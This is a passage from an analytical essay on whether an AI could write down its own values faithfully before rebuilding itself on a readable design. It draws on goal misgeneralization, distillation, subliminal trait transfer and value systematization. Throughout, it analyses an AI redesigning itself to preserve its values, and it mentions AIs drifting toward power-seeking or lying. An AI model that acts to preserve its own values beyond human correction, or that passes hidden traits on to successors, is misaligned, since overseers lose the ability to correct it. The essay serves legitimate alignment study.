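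The text of the Model Spec does seem to be part of the problem, though. Three language models from different companies judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. All five failed in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, but in 5.1% of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly, even though their different answers should have made it more likely that at least one was acceptable. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the principles conflict. For example, the spec requires a model to assume that users have good intentions, but also to withhold information that might be dangerous.

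The judges often disagreed about what the text required. Across 5,000 responses, each pair of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged the curriculum acceptable because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omissions violated the requirement to be factually accurate.

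Sometimes the specification was too vague to distinguish between different answers. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives, yet the judges accepted all the responses. A successor could therefore follow a specification like this fully and still be noticeably less helpful than the original.

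### Which standard did each method meet?

Fitted utilities do well on the weakest standard of fidelity, making the same choices as the network in the situations tested, as long as the test questions have the same form as those used for the fit. They fail the second standard, making the same choices in every situation, because a new task can change the exchange rates. Findeis and colleagues also tested their lists against the first standard, and on the reversed data the lists reproduced about two-thirds of the choices at best. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a known theorem shows that an agent's preferences can't be determined from its behaviour without assumptions about how the agent makes mistakes.

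Anthropic compared the recovered Claude document with another text, so it didn't test whether the document matches the model's values. Zhang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from a specification to the behaviour of models trained on it, so their results are mainly about implementation.

None of these studies tested the third standard by showing a model a draft of its own values and asking whether it endorsed them on reflection. The closest result is that exchange rates between lives moved towards one-to-one when models could reason first. If that holds more generally, a model might, after some thought, reject a specification based on its own quick answers.

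## Does writing the specification require having read the values already?

An AI may have to interpret its own weights to find out what its values are before it can write them down. If so, it would have to do this before it could begin rebuilding on a readable design, although the rebuild is supposed to free it from having to interpret its weights.

### The argument

The objection has three premises:

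1. A specification is faithful only if it matches the network's values.
2. To confirm the match, the AI needs access to those values that doesn't come from the specification.
3. The only such access is self-reading, whether from the network's weights or from its behaviour.

If all three are true, the AI can't confirm that a specification is faithful without self-reading.

The first premise only restates what fidelity means. The second is hard to dispute. Suppose an AI writes "I value honesty" and checks this by asking whether an agent that values honesty would have written it. The draft passes, but a draft naming almost any other value would pass the same kind of check. The third premise is more doubtful, because an AI can run its old network without understanding it, and running it is also a kind of access.

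The conclusion is also only about confirming a match. A lucky guess could be perfectly faithful.

### Writing, checking and recognising

An AI can write a draft without reading the values, but a blind guess has little chance of being right. Suppose a specification has to answer 30 independent yes-or-no questions about the AI's values. There are about a billion possible drafts, and only one gets every answer right. If the AI could test each answer separately, it would need 30 tests. If it could only find out whether a whole draft was right, it would have to try about half a billion drafts on average. Writing the specification is therefore easy for an AI that has a good way of checking it, and most of the difficulty is in finding one.

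Checking the draft specification means comparing it with the network. A third task is to tell which of the network's tendencies are values and which are mistakes. This can be hard even with a complete record of what the network does.

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), illustrates the third task. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. In 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Someone writing a specification could say that the agent wants yellow things and count the other 11% as mistakes. They could also include a weaker attraction to lines, or a tendency to get stuck in corners, since the agent sometimes got stuck there.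 All these descriptions fit the agent's recorded behavior, so choosing between them requires a view about what the agent was trying to do.

### Matching behaviour

The simplest way to avoid reading the network's values is to write a specification that produces the same choices as the network. Langosco and colleagues also showed how this can go wrong, using a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets ten points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same result on every level.

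When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles well, so it hadn't simply become confused. A specification that read "get the coin" would have fitted everything the agent did in training and still been wrong.

One level with a moved coin is enough to reveal the error, but somebody has to think of moving the coin. Besides "get the coin" and "go right", the agent's goal might have been to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

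These tests work well, but the experimenters had to suspect that the coin, the wall and the direction might matter before they could design them. That is already a form of self-reading, which includes learning from behaviour. The tests reveal only differences someone thought to test for. "Go right" is the best explanation so far, but a rule nobody has considered may fit just as well.

Small differences in training can produce agents that behave alike but have different goals. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it when it was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. An observer who saw only ordinary levels would have trouble telling these agents from the original agent. *CoinRun* (2023)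 describes another remedy, in which an agent continues learning on the changed levels without reward information.

These remedies help engineers who want an agent to learn a particular goal. An AI that wants to preserve its values must instead find out which goal it already has. Training itself on more varied levels might give it a clearer goal, but perhaps a different one from the goal it had before.

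### Distillation

Distillation seems to avoid the need to think of the right tests. A new network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of the old network, the teacher. If the student matched the teacher in every situation, it would meet the second standard of fidelity even if nobody knew either network's values.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely student networks match the teacher networks they are trained to copy. In several experiments the two networks had the same design, so a perfect copy was possible. With a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test images. With a larger one that sorts pictures into 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added many artificial pictures to the training data. They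 also tried a teacher made up of five networks and many ways of varying the training pictures, and the highest agreement they reached was 86%.

Even these figures may overstate how much the students copied. Students trained to imitate a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much, presumably because all the networks got many of the pictures right.

Students often failed to match the teacher even on the pictures they had trained on, so a lack of examples was not the main problem. One student agreed with its teacher on 79% of those pictures after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Starting close to the teacher worked much better. Stanton and colleagues started the student's training from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 25% teacher weights, the student still matched poorly after training, but with 37.5% it reached nearly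 100% agreement. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training made no difference to agreement.

A successor with a new design can't use this solution because it can't start from the old network's final weights. However, the experiments used small image networks, and a superintelligence might be much better at training students. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that agreement between student and teacher never reached 100%.

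Distillation can also transfer traits that people can't see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a language model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened only when the two models shared a base model. Nature Asia reports that the mechanism was still unclear and that the traits studied, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple.

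*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a low-compute training method that keeps a model's weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. Its "rank" determines how complicated that addition can be. In one experiment, the teacher was a copy of Alibaba's open model Qwen instructed to love wolves. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. A student trained on the teacher's numbers at rank 32 mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. At rank 2 the figure was 1%, and at rank 512 it was about 10%. Across the animals tested, the effect disappeared when training could change all the weights.

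The wolf figure also fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues left out the system prompt that the student had seen during training. However, Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so it is hard to know how far the LoRA explanation applies.

The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, if the teacher prefers emerald, the student might come to prefer another colour.

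These results are only partly encouraging for an AI that wants to keep its values. Traits can pass to a student without anyone reading them, which is what the AI would want from distillation. But this transfer seems to need closely related models, and a readable system with a new design would not be closely related to the old network. The AI also couldn't learn which traits had transferred by inspecting the training data, because a preference for owls can be transmitted through lists of numbers.

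Distillation also normally produces another neural network, so even a perfect student would have its values in weights. A student can instead be a readable program, like the decision trees researchers extracted from game-playing networks, but the AI still has to find out whether the program matches the network outside the situations the program was trained on.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

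In CoinRun, the right experiment could distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that remains after every possible experiment. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its mathematics applies to any agent that might make mistakes.

They start with an agent's policy, π, which is a complete list of what it does in every situation. An observer wants to explain the policy using two things. One is a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's skills, biases and errors. An explanation fits if

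p(R) = π

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π, which proves the theorem. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Three explanations fit every policy. The simple controller from the earlier proof, which heats the room only when it is cold, illustrates them. The last column shows what happens if someone keeps the reward function but replaces the planner with one that is good at getting rewards.

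| Planner | Reward function | Result with a good planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the controller does, 0 for anything else | The same behaviour as before, including any mistakes |
| Indifferent: ignores rewards and follows the old policy | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the controller does, 0 for anything else | Heating when the room is warm and none when it is cold |

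A successor that kept the old planner would behave the same under all three explanations. But one reason for the rebuild is to plan better, and the behavior of a successor with a better planner would depend on which reward function the AI wrote down.

Choosing the simplest explanation is not a reliable way to find the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any explanation that fits gives the policy, and this step takes very little extra code, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The three explanations in the table each consist of that program plus a few lines, so they are all close to the shortest possible. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

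Reversing an explanation also makes it barely more complex, since it adds only two minus signs. If an agent seems to want money and to be fairly good at getting it, it could equally want to be poor and be bad at that.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of human values would be far more complicated than the explanations in the table. For example, it would have to specify how much an irrelevant number influences what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They offer this part as a conjecture, and it may not hold for an AI with fewer biases. The shortest description of a good chess program may well be that it searches for moves that lead to checkmate. Even then, it would take only slightly longer to describe the program as wanting to lose and choosing the moves that work worst for that goal.

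Nobody would take that explanation seriously, because people assume that capable agents mostly want what they achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption "normative", since observation alone can't establish it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites their work to support the claim that demonstrations generally can't identify rewards robustly. Researchers who fit utilities to language models' choices also make such an assumption when they treat errors as following a bell curve.

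A superintelligence could reasonably assume that it is good at getting what it wants. This would rule out the anti-rational and indifferent planners, but not the perfect planner, under which every habit counts as a value and every error as intentional. To improve on that explanation, the AI would have to decide which of its actions were mistakes, and that requires a more detailed assumption.

### What the weights add

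The theorem concerns behaviour, but an AI can also inspect its own weights. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show how this can help. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

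She may want to win money. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, in which case she would call because his confidence had convinced her that he held the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet her call fits both. Someone who could read the algorithm she used could tell which goal she had. If she wants to win, it might calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above a half. If she wants to lose, it might estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half.

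Reading a network's weights can help in a similar way. Gao and colleagues read a circuit in a small language model and used it to predict that the model would fail on very long lists, a mistake they might never have found by trial and error. An AI that understood its own circuits could find situations in which two draft specifications conflict without having to guess them. It could also check whether it contained anything like the backwards planner.

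Researchers have read some hidden preferences directly from weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the transfer of traits to a direction in the model's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a student's new trait from the change in its weights, using directions that correspond to words in the base model. This method doesn't need the training data, where the trait is hard to see.

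The conditions for this were favourable because a single word could describe the trait and the researchers could compare the student with its earlier version. An AI trying to read all its values has no earlier version that differs only in having no values.

The poker example also relies on labels. Its algorithm has variables with names like "Alice's cards" and "chance of winning". Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading the algorithm helps only if those names mean what they seem to mean. A network's weights have no names, so a reader has to work out what each part represents, and several descriptions can fit the same internals perfectly, as they did for the exclusive-or networks.

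Engineers may know what a part of an agent does and still not know what the agent values. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how good each situation was. Engineers looking for the agent's values might well start with the critic. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave much higher scores at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the agent could pass through the final wall, the critic's score was highest just before the wall, and the actor kept going past it.

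The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to go right, but neither had learned to value the coin. A successor built from a specification of the critic would stop at the wall, whereas one built from a specification of the actor would run on. More detailed knowledge of the weights would explain how each component works, but not which one counts as the agent's values. The actor chooses what the agent does, which is a good reason to favour it, but this again depends on what "values" means.

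### A reader that checks its own work

An AI that reads its weights to write a specification of its values may use the same tools to check it. Suppose a complete specification would have 500 items and the tools miss 25 of them. The AI writes down the other 475, then compares them with what the tools find in the network. The check finds no omissions because the tools miss the same 25 items again.

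An independent check that finds 80% of errors would catch 20 of the 25. That would leave five, or 1% of what matters. Most checks would be somewhere in between. If the reader misses a share m, the checker has the same blind spot for a fraction s of those misses, and it catches a fraction c of the rest, the share that remains is:

m × (s + (1 − s) × (1 − c))

If the original error rate (m) is 5%, 40% of those errors fall in the shared blind spot (s), and the check catches 80% of the rest (c), the remaining error rate is 2.6%. The check removes only about half of the errors.

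The percentages count all values equally, even though leaving out a reluctance to kill could be a disaster and leaving out a preference for one font over another would hardly matter.

A superintelligence could run a million copies of itself as checkers, but they would all have the same blind spots. An AI with different training would be more independent, if the first AI could trust it. A checker trained on the first AI's outputs would be a worse choice, because research on subliminal learning suggests that it might inherit some of the traits it was supposed to look for. A Stanford textbook similarly warns that using AI to help people evaluate AI can create circular dependencies.

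Using different kinds of evidence may help more than using more copies. Behavioural tests miss differences that nobody has thought to test for, while weight-reading tools miss whatever they can't interpret. These failures have different causes, so each method should catch some of the other's errors. When the results conflict, as with the actor and the critic, the AI at least learns that it has more to find out.

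### Checking can be easier than finding

A good reply to the presupposition argument is that people often check answers they couldn't have found themselves. A solved sudoku takes a minute to verify, and a simple program can check a proof that took years to discover. Perhaps an AI could likewise recognise a correct specification of its values without first knowing what they are.

Specifications are easy to refute in this way. A single level with a moved coin can refute "get the coin". The Stanford textbook describes debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's outputs, and a similar method could work here. One AI would propose a specification, another would look for a situation where the network doesn't act as the specification predicts, and running the network would settle any dispute.

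Confirming a specification is harder, because it has to be right in situations that nobody has tried. A standard rule of thumb is that if the specification and the network agree in all of n randomly chosen situations, the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests without a disagreement, the rate is probably below 0.1%. An AI that makes a million decisions a day could still depart from its old values in 1,000 of them.

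The rule also assumes that future situations resemble those in the tests. A billion ordinary CoinRun levels would have supported "get the coin" just as well as 3,000. Checking a specification is therefore easier than finding one under the weakest standard of fidelity, which concerns only tested situations. For stronger standards, the AI needs a reason to think that it has tested the right kinds of situation.

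### Reading and writing in rounds

The AI also doesn't have to read its values all at once. In the story in *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*, the paper clip AI looks inside a possible successor and only vaguely understands its structure, but it finds a cluster of neurons that seems to represent paper clips and to make the successor rate a situation more highly. That is far too little to write a specification, but it is enough to predict, for instance, that the successor will prefer a room with more paper clips. The AI can test this prediction in a simulation.

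If the prediction fails, the AI corrects its reading and makes another prediction. Each improvement can also help it build better tools. Early thermometer makers had a similar problem because they had no true temperatures to check their instruments against. They made progress by comparing different thermometers and finding out why the measurements differed.

This process can be quick if the AI has a good list of possibilities. With 1,000 candidate specifications, ten tests that each rule out half of those remaining would leave about one. If every candidate fails, the AI learns that its list was incomplete. But if a wrong candidate passes every test, the error goes undetected.

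Blind spots also limit what repeated rounds can fix. Suppose the first reading misses 5% of what matters, the AI's tools can find four-fifths of this, and each round removes half of the remaining errors they can find. The total falls from 5% to 3%, then 2%, then 1.5%, but never below 1%. New kinds of tools could lower that limit, and a superintelligence would probably invent some. But it would have trouble knowing how much it still missed, because it can't count errors that none of its tools detect.

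This reply defeats the simplest version of the presupposition argument. The AI doesn't need a complete reading of the values before it starts writing, because it can write a draft from a rough reading and use the draft's failures to improve that reading.

### Replacing one part at a time

The AI might also convert itself gradually. It could replace a small part of the network with readable code, test the whole system, and go on to the next part if the system's behavior hasn't changed. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they replaced most of the neurons in their addition network with formulas.

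It may be possible to test small parts of a network completely, unlike the whole network. A component with two 16-bit inputs has about 4.3 billion input combinations, and a computer can try them all. If every replacement were exact, the final program would make the same choices as the original network in every situation, and the AI would have confirmed this without finding out what it valued.

This is a counterexample to the third premise, at least in principle. In practice, a neuron in a large language model may have thousands of inputs, far too many for a complete test. The AI would instead need to prove each part correct or accept approximations.

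Small approximation errors can add up over many replacements, although some might be harmless or cancel out. The AI could catch gradual drift by comparing each version with the original network rather than with the previous version, and then undo the latest steps. But it would notice drift only in the situations it tested.

An exact conversion might produce code that doesn't state any values. A reader would still have to work out which values millions of lines of code together implement. That would probably be easier than working them out from weights, so the conversion would be useful, but the AI would still have the problem of reading its own values.

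Improving the parts during the conversion makes testing harder. If the AI replaces its poor arithmetic with a calculator, some of its decisions should change, and a test for identical behaviour would reject the calculator. The AI then has to decide which changes are improvements and which are changes in its values. This is easy for arithmetic, but if the AI replaced the part that estimates how much a person is suffering and then made different choices, it might not be able to tell whether it had corrected an error or started to care about something else.

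### How much of the argument survives?

An AI can write down some of its values before it knows all of them. It can improve a rough draft in rounds, and an exact conversion could preserve values that nobody had read.

Even if an AI can write a specification without having read its values first, it has good reason to believe that the specification matches them only as far as it has evidence about the network that doesn't depend on the specification. The evidence it needs depends on the standard of fidelity. To confirm a match in tested situations, the AI only has to run the network. To confirm a match in every situation, it needs either an exact conversion or a good understanding of the weights. If the specification must be one the AI would endorse on reflection, the AI also has to judge which of its tendencies are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour can't settle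 this without further assumptions, and the CoinRun agent's actor and critic suggest that the weights may not settle it either.

A superintelligence therefore still has to read its values to write them out, although having them written out could make later redesigns much safer. Most of the reading has to happen during the first conversion, when the AI's tools are weakest. The earlier comparison of repeated redesigns assumed that this conversion fails one time in ten. An AI that checked its specification only with the tools it had used to write it couldn't reliably tell whether the real failure rate was one in ten or one in two.

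## Can conflicting drives be turned into consistent principles without changing them?

Even an AI that can see everything in its own network that affects its choices may find many separate drives rather than a list of values. Each drive may be active only in some situations, and some may conflict. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* is in this position when it asks which of its preferences are its real goals. A specification has to either keep such conflicts or settle them, and settling them may change what the AI values.

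### Drives that depend on context

Shard theory is an account of how a mind could come to have conflicting drives. Pope, Turner and colleagues developed it in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of forum posts. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and certain circumstances activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Over time this produces a friendship shard, which influences how the person plans a weekend but probably not how they fill in a tax form.

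The posts support the theory mostly by argument, but at least one small network fits it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and other researchers studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly control where the agent went by changing them. The specification "get the cheese" would leave out the corner, and adding "go to the corner" would still not specify which goal takes priority.

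### Three repairs for one cycle

Imagine an AI adviser that prefers honesty to kindness, kindness to obedience, and obedience to honesty. It might have picked up each preference from a different kind of training example. No ranking fits all three, but reversing any one of them produces a ranking:

| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Honesty over kindness | Kindness, obedience, honesty |
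| Kindness over obedience | Obedience, honesty, kindness |
| Obedience over honesty | Honesty, kindness, obedience |

Each repair keeps two of the three original preferences, so none is more faithful than the others by that count. But the resulting adviser ranks kindness highest after the first repair, obedience after the second, and honesty after the third. The three preferences don't determine which repair to make, so the AI needs a further preference about how to repair itself.

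The AI could reverse its weakest preference. If it chooses honesty over kindness 90% of the time, kindness over obedience 80% of the time and obedience over honesty 60% of the time, it would reverse the last of these and put honesty first. However, the strength of a language model's preferences can change with the task. If it chose obedience over honesty 85% of the time in another task, its weakest preference would be kindness over obedience, and the same rule would put obedience first. The AI might also have reasons to use a different rule, such as keeping the preferences it acquired earliest.

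Asking the repaired system whether it approves of the repair doesn't help, because it would probably approve whether the repair favored honesty or obedience. Endorsement on reflection, the third standard of fidelity, is informative only if the AI reflects before the repair, while it still has all three preferences.

The AI could also keep the cycle by listing the three preferences as they are and adding a rule for situations in which all three values conflict. That preserves every choice between two values, but it leaves the AI open to the wasted effort that Omohundro warned about. If the three conflicts rarely come up together, the AI might accept that risk. Its old preferences still wouldn't determine what the extra rule should be.

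According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the further preference would come from the AI's other drives. The AI uses them to decide how to fix what it currently counts as a flaw, such as a conflict between two drives. People who are torn between spite and reconciliation often choose reconciliation, but they do so because of other human motives. The supplement gives the example of an AI with one drive that leads it to inflame users' psychosis and another that leads it to hallucinate. How it chose between them would depend on whatever other strange drives it had.

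So the order of repairs can also matter. If the adviser first settles a conflict in favour of obedience, obedience will have more influence over how it settles the next one. Two identical copies that settled different conflicts first could end up with different principles, even if both approved of every step.

### From many values to a few

An AI might look for a principle behind its drives instead of repairing conflicts one at a time. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) describes a mind that comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Just as scientists balance a theory's simplicity against its fit to the data, the mind balances simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping the values and goals it already has.

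His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever that is useful. The new principle explains why honesty usually seemed good, but the person no longer values honesty for its own sake.

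Ngo worries that an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to see all three as instances of gaining power over the world. The same value can also fit under more than one principle. In his examples, an AI might combine human morality with cooperation between AIs and arrive at "benevolence towards other agents", or combine it with obedience and arrive at doing what the human would have wanted in some idealised setting. Neither principle follows from the original values alone.

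A commenter on the post asked why an AI would replace its values with a simpler one. The commenter argued that an AI that values X, Y and Z would still care about them after discovering that a simpler value W would generate all three. It might use W as a quick estimate when it has to decide fast, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that X, Y and Z are often too poorly defined for this. For example, many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley and wrong to push a man in front of it, but they also think it makes no moral difference whether someone acts with a lever or with their hands. The first commenter replied that such people do still act, so one could describe them as following whichever consideration is stronger at the time. Another commenter suggested that they could add a special case for each new conflict, as chess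 experts learn finer and finer exceptions to their rules.

The commenters seem right that a conflict doesn't force anyone to adopt W. An AI can add exceptions instead, which would change its existing values less. But each exception lengthens the specification, and someone has to decide what the exception should be.

Ngo also gives reasons why AIs might simplify their values less than people do. People have a strong urge to systematise their moral views but rarely try to systematise their taste in food. He expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because human brains are more limited in size and data and so need simplicity more. A superintelligence with plenty of memory might be content with messy values, in which case their specification would have to be equally messy.

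### Can rules capture a way of judging?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person's moral outlook can be written down as rules. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that it can't. However subtle the rules, a person who applied them mechanically would eventually reach a verdict that seemed wrong to them. This could happen even if they hadn't changed their mind, because their outlook may never have fitted a set of rules.

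McDowell's example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right, even if respecting it will upset someone else. Or a person may miss a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. They could have acted on other concerns that evening, but they acted on concern for the friend because the friend's trouble stood out as what mattered. McDowell denies that anyone could rank these concerns in advance for every situation.

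McDowell argues that a person who judges consistently need not be following a rule, even one they can't state. He uses an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes the correct numbers up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that this is the same as before. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 was compatible with continuing this way. For McDowell, our confidence that other people will go on as we do rests on interests, feelings and a sense of similarity that we share with them. When we teach someone a moral outlook, we give examples and an "and so on" that works only if the listener has caught on.

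This could be a practical problem when an AI is rebuilt, because the successor would have a different design and might not treat the same things as similar as the old network did. Something like this may have happened when GPT-3.5-Turbo could not use the principles that GPT-4o had written for the reversed choices.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, goes further than McDowell. Particularists doubt that morality depends on principles. Dancy's main argument is that a fact can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and an especially good reason if the mood is too sombre. Dancy still allows that a principle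 can serve as a "reminder" of the importance a property can have, as Smith (2006) notes in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that right actions must still share a pattern that can be described without moral words. We might judge that someone was wrong to break a promise, change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change back when we learn that it also led to many more deaths. Descriptive facts evidently guide our judgement, and we learned to respond to them from a finite number of examples. If there were no such pattern, they argue, we couldn't have learned from those examples how to judge new cases.

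Dancy's variable reasons don't refute this, because the variation could itself follow a pattern. For example, a rule could state that humour counts in favour of a remark unless the remark is offensive. Particularists also answer that right actions may have no common shape in descriptive terms, and that a learner can still pick up the moral concept. Tsu (2012) defends this answer in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. McDowell thinks that teaching changes which similarities a pupil is sensitive to, and that guessing a universal formula from a few examples would be even more remarkable.

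A neural network's judgements come from a finite calculation, so they follow a pattern, if only in the weights. That settles part of the dispute, and McDowell could accept it, because he agrees that a physical mechanism might predict what a person will do. But he denies that a person's judgements follow from a formula in the terms they reason in, such as kindness and rights. Readable values would have to be stated in terms like those. The argument of Jackson and his co-authors guarantees that a pattern exists, but not that anybody could read it.

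### How long is the pattern?

The number of rules depends on how much the considerations affect one another. Suppose an AI's judgements depend on 20 or 40 considerations, each of which is either present or absent:

| How the considerations combine | Entries for 20 | Entries for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Each always counts for the same amount | 20 | 40 |
| Each pair can also have an effect of its own | 210 | 820 |
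| Every combination needs its own verdict | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |

The values in the first row fit on a page. A superintelligence might be able to store those in the last row, but nobody could call them principles. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement among philosophers on both sides that a list of all possible situations with their correct moral verdicts wouldn't count as a principle, even if it were true. Such a list is "massively disjunctive" and full of irrelevant detail, and it explains nothing.

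Real values are probably between these extremes. A defender of rules can answer a counterexample by adding an exception, as when "killing is wrong" becomes "killing is wrong except in self-defence", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. That exception needs its own exceptions, such as for someone who started the fight or could easily have run away. If the first rule and every exception each need three exceptions, the first ten levels of exceptions contain almost 89,000 in total. The process might end much sooner, but we can't work out where it ends from an argument that a pattern exists.

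There is some reason for optimism, because a network that handles unfamiliar cases well must have learned some regularity and not just stored its training examples. The network that added numbers on a circle did this, but addition has a short rule, and training pushed the network towards it. Nothing similar guarantees that a collection of drives from thousands of different tasks has a short description.

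A specification can also be short because it leaves the hard part to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain what makes an action right from principles that people can use to decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success in the stock market but is little help to an investor deciding what to buy or sell today. "Maximise welfare" has the same problem. It is only two words long, but an AI that follows it needs an enormous world model to work out which action maximises welfare, and an account of what welfare is. If that account is a trained network, the longest part of the specification is still stored in network weights.

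### What happens to the values left out?

An AI that finds its full specification too long may try to shorten it. Deleting a value is harmless if other values always outweigh it, because no decision changes. But "always" includes future situations, and the weaker value could make a difference in those where the stronger values are already satisfied.

Ngo describes a more harmful way to lose a value. An AI brings all but one of its values under a single principle. The remaining value then accounts for so much of the specification's complexity that dropping it would make the specification much simpler.

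Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied the effects of such an omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the AI's goal includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the AI can increase one only by reducing another. The AI pursues its incomplete goal for as long as it can make further progress.

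The AI then has no reason to put resources into an attribute its goal leaves out. At first it may use spare resources, and the person may be better off. Later it takes resources from the omitted attributes, and if the process converges, they end up at the lowest level the world allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which pursuing any incomplete goal eventually makes the person's total utility arbitrarily low. When an AI's values are converted into a specification, the old network is in the person's position and the rebuilt system is in the AI's.

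How much the loss matters depends on how the values combine. Say that an AI has 100 units of resources and cares equally about four things. With a complete specification, it gives 25 units to each. If the specification omits one of them, the successor gives the other three 33.3 units each and the fourth nothing. Judged by the original values, the result could be any of these:

| How the four amounts combine | Complete specification | One value omitted |
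|---|---|---|
| Add them | 100 | 100 |
| Add their square roots | 20 | 17.3 |
| Multiply them | 390,625 | 0 |

If the four things can replace one another, omitting one loses no value. If each brings diminishing returns, omitting one loses 13% of the value, but with 100 values instead of four the loss would be only 0.5%. If the AI needs some of everything, omitting one loses all the value, however long the rest of the list is. An AI therefore can't tell whether its specification is good enough just by counting how many of its values it has included. It also has to read from the network how those values combine.

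The model's assumptions also matter. Omitted values are safer if they help achieve the listed ones, just as an AI that cares only about winning at chess will still keep its computer in good condition. They are also safer if the system stops once it has achieved enough, or if resources are so plentiful that the values don't compete for them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that it helps if the AI keeps the unmentioned attributes close to where they started, or if the person continues to correct the goal as problems appear. However, an AI with ambitious plans for the world may not want to leave most of it as it is, and correction requires someone who still has the original values and the power to act on them after the successor is running.

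### Is value fragile?

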